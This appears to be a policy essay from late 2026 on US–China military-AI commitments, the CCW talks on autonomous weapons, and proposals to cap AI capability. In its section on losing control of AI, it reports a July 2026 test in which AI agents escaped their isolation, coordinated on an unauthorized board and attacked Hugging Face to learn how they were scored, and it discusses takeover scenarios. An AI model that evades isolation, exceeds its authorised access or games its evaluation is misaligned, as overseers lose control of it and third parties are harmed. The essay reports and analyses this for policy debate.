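Several wider commitments came before the Shenzhen meeting. The main American effort is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, most of them American allies or partners, but China, Russia and India had not. Endorsing states say they will test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February draft also included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

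The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. China and the United States both endorsed the "call to action" from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but China declined to endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the organisers offered a non-binding text that affirmed human oversight and called for risk assessments, robust testing and openness about how armies make decisions with AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, and the United States and China refused.

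| Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Summit text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Refused | Refused |
| AI incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
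| Human involvement, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Reports an agreement | Has not confirmed one |

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans attributed the poor result in A Coruña to a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Each government wants everyone to be careful, but none wants to restrict its own forces if a less scrupulous enemy won't do the same.

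That may explain the reluctance to promise openness, which could help an enemy. It is a less convincing explanation for the refusal to affirm human oversight, which the United States had endorsed before and, if Bessent is right, accepted again nine months later. The United States seems to object partly to the forum, since a promise to Xi does not give 83 other countries a say. In late 2025 it had joined Russia in opposing two UN resolutions calling for more scrutiny of military AI. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

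### Why these promises were possible

The Lima and Shenzhen promises govern how the two countries use AI, and the incident channel does not limit anything. None of these measures requires either country to give up chips, models or drones, so even a small benefit to each side was enough for them to agree.

Bessent saw no link between the promise and the competition over AI, and he also said in the CNBC interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two positions are consistent as long as the promise concerns only who gives the order. The Trump administration is much less willing to accept a limit on the technology itself. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve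 American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a similar division.

Each government also has its own reasons to want human control. No American president wants a computer to start a war with a nuclear power, and China's Communist Party has always insisted that it alone commands the army. Both would probably keep humans in charge of major operations even if the other did not. The promise is therefore easy to trust, but it may not change much.

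If waiting for a human decision started to lose battles, the promise would become harder to keep and would conflict with the competition between the United States and China after all.

### Why the two governments did not make them binding

The difficulty of getting a treaty through the US Senate is the usual explanation for the lack of a binding agreement, but only a partial one. A president can also bind the United States by executive agreement, without the Senate, as Nixon did in 1972 when the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that would limit American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. The law would cover a cap on AI, but it might not cover a rule that a human must order a major attack. Even if it did, an act of Congress needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty. Congress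 approved the 1972 limits on missile launchers this way.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has agreed what human involvement means. It could mean that:

- a person approves every target;
- a person watches the system and can stop it;
- a person orders the operation, and the system does the rest.

A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could fit any of the three versions. Even the strictest version may not achieve much. An officer who has to approve 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each. The Conversation warns that people who get used to an AI system may start to approve whatever it recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. A press statement can leave these questions open, but a treaty that did so would make it easy for each side to accuse the other of cheating.

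A binding promise would also be hard to verify. From outside, an attack that a general ordered looks the same as one that software started, and both states would have strong reasons to keep inspectors away from their command systems, especially the nuclear ones. Making a promise binding helps a state mainly if it makes the other side more likely to comply, and a legal duty adds little to that likelihood when neither side can detect violations.

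Each government may also want to be free to change its mind. Before the September summit, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this will be wary of any duty that might slow it down. A treaty limits a government's freedom less than it seems to, since most arms treaties let a party leave on a few months' notice. But giving notice publicly warns the other side, while a government can drop a political commitment without telling anyone.

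### Whether promises lead to treaties

Supporters of political commitments see them as a first step toward a binding treaty. The best precedent is the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each said it had no intention of putting such weapons in space, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from doing so. Four years later the same rule became binding in the Outer Space Treaty. The earlier promises gave negotiators a text both sides had already accepted, and gave each government time to see whether the other would keep its promise.

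The talks that began in 2026 could play a similar part. In a speech on 10 November reported by The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". If officials compared how their armed forces approve an attack, they might produce the definition that the Shenzhen understanding lacks. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level talks and military contacts agreed in September as an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

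Sceptics reply that a promise can substitute for a treaty, because leaders get credit for an agreement without accepting any duties. In 1998 President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their long-range nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could check that the other had complied, either could re-aim its missiles within minutes, and the agreement never became a treaty.

A 2015 agreement on hacking is closer to the present case. Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their countries' companies, and they set up a regular dialogue and a hotline. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. The agreement did not lead to a treaty, and by 2018 a senior American intelligence official was saying that China had gone well beyond what it allowed.

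A promise can be useful even if it never becomes a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced, without a treaty or inspections, that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. The United States had brought thousands of warheads home by the following summer. A treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved within months. But the United States never confirmed whether Russia had completed its withdrawal.

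The record on AI since 2023 partly supports the sceptics. The American and Chinese governments have both become less willing to endorse texts that other countries help to write, and their promises to each other remain short and vague. Kratsios's warning suggests that the Trump administration does not want the dialogue to become anything more formal.

The Lima promise has the best chance of becoming binding. Like the ban on weapons in orbit, it forbids something that neither side much wants to do, it leaves both with other ways to deter an attack, and it is short enough to put in a treaty almost unchanged. The exact wording would still matter. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle, and the United States decided that this did not violate the Outer Space Treaty. A government that wanted to automate most of a nuclear launch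 could look for a similar loophole in the phrase "the decision to use".

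## What the military powers did in the talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could produce a binding rule, unlike the promises between Trump and Xi. They are the only current test of whether the military powers would accept such a rule for AI. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a treaty even though the rules under discussion would not reduce the American lead in models or chips.

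### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention itself contains mostly general provisions, and five protocols set the rules for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be a sixth protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the previous review conference, in 2021, many countries wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that the ban failed because several states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel, opposed it.

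A state can also use the rule to stop a discussion from starting. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers such as campaign groups, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Russia raised the same complaint at a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

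Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps the states that have the weapons in the talks. If Russia and the United States did agree to a rule, it would cover far more autonomous weapons than one they rejected.

### What the draft rules would prohibit

A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026.

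The group first had to agree on what an autonomous weapon was, which it had never managed before. Its working description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers meant it to do. According to a UN transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day how to read it. A drone that can attack only a particular tank formation picked out by officers falls outside the description, because the officers have chosen the targets, but a drone that can search an area for any tank and select which to hit falls inside it. The radar-hunting Harpy presumably would too.

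The draft divides the weapons it describes into two tiers. It would prohibit those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. One example is a weapon that could never distinguish soldiers from civilians. Armies could use the others if people exercised enough control and judgment to keep the attack lawful, and if the state took steps to reduce risks and made sure that someone remained accountable.

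Most autonomous weapons would therefore stay legal. Italy's delegate noted that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control.

The draft became weaker in its final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer refers to:

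- the design and development of autonomous weapons;
- ethical considerations;
- whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The first cut brings the draft closer to a rule that covers only how weapons are used. The third removes standards that could have made the rule more demanding. For instance, if an army had to be able to trace each attack back to a decision, it would need to keep records that investigators could later request. Human Rights Watch still thought the remaining text was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

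### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, open negotiations on a binding protocol.

Support for negotiations had grown during the year. More than 40 states backed them at the start of the experts' March session and more than 70 by the end, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its membership. Midway through the conference the count had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, so part of the rise from 76 to 98 may come from a broader definition of support.

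Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on the Monday. The proposal shrank over the following days (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
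| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of its account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. But news agencies describe the same outcome. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

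The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The parties would have to accept that recommendation by consensus too. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026.

A mandate to "negotiate" a protocol, rather than "elaborate" a text, would have settled that the text was meant to become law, though the two may not differ much in practice, since diplomats will argue over the wording either way. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

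The opponents gave up almost nothing, since they can keep developing and fielding these weapons for two more years and still veto a protocol in 2028. Supporters of the compromise can reply that a deadline is more than the forum had before. A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility" (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, carried by The Jerusalem Post).

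### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

- In 2023, 164 states voted for a resolution that called for urgent attention to the problem and asked for a UN report. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.
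- In 2024, 161 voted in favour, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Thirteen abstained, including China, India, Israel, Poland, Türkiye and Ukraine.
- In 2025, 156 voted in favour. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.
- In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

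The United States voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but opposed the next one after Trump returned to office. It also reversed its position on a separate resolution about military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that the resolution might start the world down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

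A state's vote in the UN General Assembly is a poor guide to what it will accept in the Geneva talks. Britain and France voted for the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but neither was among the seven states that proposed a treaty.

### What the military powers asked for

At the September preparatory meeting, six of the seven main military powers in the talks described the next step they wanted, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

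Russia was the most direct. Its delegate saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, said that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them. Russia was willing to keep talking, but only in a CCW group that remained "a forum for discussions".

The United States was friendlier in tone in its speech. It praised the experts' report and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and separate subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they follow existing law. It did not reject a treaty in the speech, but Jurist reports that in November the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

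India wanted the experts to have "sufficient time" to continue their deliberations. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against creating a second set of rules elsewhere. It also reminded other delegations that states "inhabit different security realities".

Britain asked for a mandate that could "command broad support". Russia has a veto in the forum, so that mandate would have to be one it could accept. France went further and said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but its delegate added that France would help find something everyone could accept. France would probably choose a weak text that included the other powers over a strong treaty without them.

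China said it supported the continued development of rules and hoped the parties would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus. In its general statement a day earlier, recorded in another United Nations transcript, it had also favoured new rules for emerging technologies. Neither statement committed China to a treaty.

Israel opposed binding rules in November, according to the Reuters report. In earlier rounds, its delegates had argued that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons might have humanitarian as well as military advantages.

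### How much China would ban

China sounds more willing than the other two large powers to accept a prohibition, and in 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. What that is worth depends on what China means by an unacceptable weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China gave such a weapon five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
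2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon seems to need all five. The first could not be enough alone, or every rifle would be unacceptable.

Almost no weapon in service would count as unacceptable under China's paper. The Harpy lacks the fourth characteristic because it attacks only radars, and the fifth because it does not learn. China could therefore keep the Harpys it bought from Israel in the 1990s. The paper treats a weapon as acceptable if humans can suspend it at any time and it follows the basic principles of humanitarian law. A swarm of drones that hunted soldiers without any human involvement would also be acceptable if it followed those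 principles and an operator could call it off.

An army would have no good reason to want a weapon that met China's definition, because it might attack the forces that launched it. A weapon that kills regardless of the target is also already illegal. China could therefore sign a ban that used its definition without giving up anything.

The paper did not claim that its list was complete, and in September 2026 China joined the consensus on a much broader description. But that description only sets out which weapons the talks cover, and China has not said that it would prohibit more of them than it proposed in 2022.

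It is hard to know how China would act if its vote were decisive, because as long as Russia objects, China can speak in favour of new rules without having to accept any.

### Why they resisted

Russia resisted hardest, although it is far behind the United States and China in models and chips. If the powers mainly wanted to protect a lead in AI, Russia should have welcomed a limit on its two stronger rivals, and the United States should have resisted hardest. The American record does not fit that motive well either, since the United States changed its vote between 2024 and 2025 without any comparable change in its lead.

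The explanation works somewhat better for fielded forces. Russia has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, but Ukraine, its closest competitor, is not clearly behind. India and Pakistan fit the explanation better. India has the stronger armed forces and the larger technology industry, and it has resisted a treaty. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, and told the November conference that the decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The weaker of two rivals has an obvious reason to want a weapon banned before the stronger one has it in large numbers.

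Some Americans argue that regulating AI would threaten their country's lead. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says that AI regulations, particularly those China proposes, would probably disadvantage the United States more than other countries, partly because it thinks China accepts the benefits of agreements but evades the obligations.

The weapons' usefulness in battle explains more of the pattern. Russia is fighting a war in which a drone that can finish its attack despite jamming is very useful. Israel has been at war for much of the time since 2023. Ukraine and Poland have strong reasons to oppose Russia at the UN, but they abstained in 2024 when Russia voted against the resolution, probably because they did not want to restrict weapons they might need to fight Russia.

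The sources disagree about how far these weapons have spread. Stop Killer Robots (2026) says that armies are already deploying them, for example in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in select instances. The Conversation describes the battlefield robots in Ukraine as firmly under human control. If autonomous weapons are still fairly rare, governments are protecting expected uses more than current ones. A ban is also easiest to enforce while the weapons are rare, because armies do not yet depend on them.

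Russia officially argues that new rules are unnecessary because humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. The majority replies that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* explains that the person who launches such a weapon will probably not know exactly who or what it will hit. An officer is supposed to judge whether an attack is lawful, which is hard without knowing the target.

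A state that sincerely believed existing law was sufficient might still object to restating it in a new treaty. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, so a treaty that only "codified" this duty would give them a new obligation. Türkiye made this point in September, when it insisted that every "must" in the experts' text applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It also did not want the text read as requiring it to share source code or training data.

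That defence does not apply to Russia, which has ratified the 1977 protocol. By Friday afternoon the proposed treaty would mostly have specified and codified existing law, but Russia still refused. It then objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", although humanitarian law consists largely of those. Russia's behaviour suggests that it wants to avoid any process that could limit its weapons, regardless of existing law.

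The Dutch defence minister blamed distrust for the failure in A Coruña. Distrust is a good reason not to ratify a treaty on autonomous weapons, because inspectors would struggle to tell a legal drone from an illegal one. It is a weaker reason not to negotiate, since diplomats can discuss inspections during the talks and a state that dislikes the result can stay out. The opponents in Geneva were not waiting for better verification, either. India worried more about stigma, which can hurt a state even if it never signs a treaty.

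The most plausible explanation is that Russia and Israel want the weapons for wars they are fighting or expect to fight, and that the Trump administration also objects in principle to international rules on AI. Distrust makes both positions easier to defend. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives more weight to competition between the great powers and argues that the United States and China are both abandoning efforts at restraint. This explanation fits the two countries' refusal to sign in A Coruña, but not Russia's leading part in Geneva.

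Even in a treaty that preserves a lead, a rule on how weapons are used is easy to accept only if countries give up little by following it. For an army in the middle of a war, the loss of a useful weapon may outweigh the treaty's benefits, even though neither side loses ground in the AI race.

### A treaty without the major powers

In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW talks ended without agreement, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to negotiate elsewhere. States did this with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

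States that support negotiations have three main routes to a treaty. A willing group could negotiate by themselves, as states did for landmines. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. Or the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could use its Article 8, which Panama and Palestine have both raised. It lets a majority of the parties convene a conference to consider a new protocol. Of the 128 parties, 70 supported negotiations in September, more than the 65 needed. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus. Under Article 8, a single party therefore probably couldn't stop negotiations from starting but could still block the final protocol.

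A treaty made outside the CCW could be much stricter, because the states writing it would not need Russian or American consent. Sri Lanka and Palestine, for example, want to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, which the experts' text does not do. Members could also promise not to make such weapons or help others make them, so the treaty would bind their companies as well as their armies. If many European countries joined, their forces would need to know what they could lawfully do alongside American units that used the weapons. American planners might then find it easier to keep a human in control during joint operations.

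Such a treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel. India would almost certainly stay out, and China probably would too unless the treaty adopted a definition close to China's. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, has said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Ukraine could hardly join while Russia stayed out. The treaty would therefore leave out most of the states likely to build or use these weapons soon.

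Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding instrument without the states that have significant capabilities would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa, which wants the CCW to negotiate, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere. The Philippines, by contrast, said that the issue should not be left mostly to the great military powers.

Singapore is right about the near future, because a ban that Russia ignores will not protect a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian drone. The supply of parts would hardly change either, since the computer in Russia's V2U drone came from an American company. The treaty could do more in countries that have not yet bought autonomous weapons. It would give their governments a reason to refuse them and some confidence that neighbours who joined would do the same, much as the NPT did for Sweden. Unlike the NPT's non-nuclear members, these countries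 would get no promises from the powers that kept the weapons.

The treaty's members would accept limits while the strongest states accepted none, so it would preserve the military powers' advantage without their having to sign it. Military planners in Washington and Moscow might not mind that, but their diplomats have insisted that the CCW is the right place to discuss autonomous weapons, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. The threat to leave the CCW gives the majority some leverage over the drafting in 2027 and 2028, if it is willing to carry out the threat.

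## Whether fear of losing control of AI would change the calculation

The governments that resisted new rules in Geneva expected to control whatever autonomous weapons they built. Some researchers and AI executives doubt that anyone could control the most advanced AI. If they are right, a cap on AI capabilities might benefit even the leading state, because its lead would not protect it from AI that no one can control.

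### Why a leader might want a cap

The argument rests on four premises:

1. AI that is far more capable than people could act against the wishes of the government or company that built it.
2. The damage would reach the state that built it as well as everyone else.
3. Competition makes such a disaster more likely, and no state can remove the danger by stopping alone.
4. A cap on all the leading developers would make it much less likely.

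If all four conditions hold, the leading power should accept a cap whenever it cares more about avoiding the danger than about keeping its lead.

The best evidence that developers can lose control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

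The July attack did little damage, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about what a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions would do. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, though this is a guess about systems that did not yet exist. The attack shows that a company can lose control of its agents for a while, but it is much weaker evidence that agents could hold out against a government determined to shut them down.

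OpenAI's leaders worry that people could lose control of AI even if developers give it the right goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

The danger to the leading country depends on the system. A superintelligence that treated people as an obstacle would threaten every country, but a drone swarm that malfunctioned over an enemy's trenches would not. The fear of losing control therefore gives states a reason to cap the most capable general models, but little reason to limit the narrower systems that make up most military AI today.

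A country that paused AI development alone would not achieve much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

### How likely disaster has to be

A simple calculation shows what the leader has to believe. Let W be the value of continuing the race if nobody loses control, C the value of the cap, L the loss if control fails, and p the chance that the race ends that way. If the cap removes the danger completely, the leader prefers it when

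p > (W − C) / (W + L).

If C is 10, L is 1,000 and W is 100, the leader should sign when it puts the chance of disaster above about 8 per cent. If W is 200, that threshold rises to about 16 per cent. A leader that put the chance at 10 per cent would therefore sign if W were 100 but keep racing if it were 200. A rival that expects to lose the race has less to give up by signing, so a smaller chance of disaster should persuade it.

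Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The draft agreement cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that could outperform people at every task. A defence ministry might put that chance far lower, and no experiment can settle which estimate is right before someone builds the system.

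### The same abilities attract armed forces

The usual reply is that the abilities that make AI more dangerous also make it more valuable to a military. Software that can break into protected networks, coordinate hundreds of copies of itself and keep going when defenders remove some of them is a hazard if it chooses its own targets. The same abilities make it useful as a weapon when a general chooses the targets.

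Ferguson argues that no human organisation could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that only AI-enabled defences could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. Ferguson also expects AI systems that can plan and manage battles and, eventually, entire wars. A government that believed this would also fear falling behind, a more familiar danger than losing control of a machine.

Even people who call for limits accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says countries have a growing security stake in the most capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

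If W and L grow in proportion, the calculation hardly changes. With W at 1,000 and L at 10,000, the leader should sign once the chance of disaster reaches about 9 per cent, almost the same as before. Higher stakes alone therefore do not favour a cap. More powerful AI favours one if it also makes governments think disaster is more likely, or if they decide, as Fearon argues, that nuclear weapons would keep the winner from using much of the prize.

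### A treaty that would bind armed forces

Proposals to cap all advanced AI date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft agreement of November 2025 is much more detailed and comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction.

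The MIRI draft sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations that go into training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |

The upper limit is below what it took to train leading models in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. States and companies could keep using existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train any of them further.

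Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a secret project of that size would take almost two years to reach the upper limit.

The draft would also restrict research. Better methods have been cutting by about two-thirds each year the computing power needed for a given level of ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 after four years, close to the level at which monitoring begins. Governments would therefore have to stop some scientists from publishing, or even doing, their work.

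Under these rules, each state would promise not to conduct forbidden training itself or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to conduct it. If the Pentagon wanted to train a large model on secret satellite images, it would have to give an international body supervised access to the code and data, and a Chinese inspector could refuse permission. Most small models for guiding drones would fall outside the rules because they need little computing power.

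MIRI's researchers admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States could keep its best existing models and run more copies of them than China could, but it could no longer use its extra chips to train better models. China would also get an equal vote on the council that governs the agreement, and either country could block a change there. Restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had shown for years that they could control advanced AI.

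A halt is a much better offer for China than a treaty that freezes American superiority, but it makes sense for the United States only if the probability of losing control of AI is high. According to the draft, neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one.

### Limits that companies could adopt

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the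 rules.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so the limit would be a minimum score.

How the limits affected the lead would depend on how companies got permission to pass them. If the leader had to wait at a limit, its lead would shrink. But if it was also ahead in safety research, it might get permission to continue first and keep its lead. The limits would restrain Chinese companies only if those companies took part, and Altman and Brockman address every frontier lab, not only American ones.

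Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training teaches models tasks such as writing code, and perplexity does not measure it.

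Some numerical evidence supports the objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that downloadable models at the same perplexity have improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

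After the Washington treaty limited battleships in 1922, navies built more cruisers. AI companies might similarly respond to a perplexity limit by doing more reinforcement learning. That would be a serious weakness in a military treaty, since reinforcement learning can improve skills such as hacking. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, so the United States could keep pulling ahead while obeying the limit.

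Amodei's plan is more explicit about the lead. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may improve, with government support where the law requires it. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with China while keeping their export controls. Amodei thinks this would give researchers time to make AI safer without giving up the American lead.

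That may be possible among American companies, but China has less reason to want it because it would have to slow its own progress while the United States restricted its access to chips. China would probably agree only if it feared losing control of AI more than staying behind.

Other critics object to who is proposing the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Beijing could make a similar complaint about any cap Washington proposed while the United States was ahead.

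### The British proposal and the military gap

The day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

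None of those subjects requires a ceiling on capability, so the compact would probably preserve the lead. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so it is a useful place to seek agreement, but it decides by consensus. A compact between governments could cover their armed forces, but it would have to say so explicitly.

| Proposal | Whom it would restrain | Military programmes | Effect on the American lead |
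|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | States and everyone under their jurisdiction | Covered if they train large models | Gives most of it up |
| Altman and Brockman | Companies that agree | Not covered directly | Could shrink it if Chinese companies join |
| Amodei | Companies first, governments later | Not covered at first | Intended to preserve it |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that agree | Depends on the text | Probably none |

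Limits on companies would still affect armed forces for a while, because companies own most of the chips and the best models. A defence ministry could not buy a model that no company was willing to train. But it could build its own or order a company to build one, and it would be more tempted to do so if the limits on companies left a gap that a military programme could fill.

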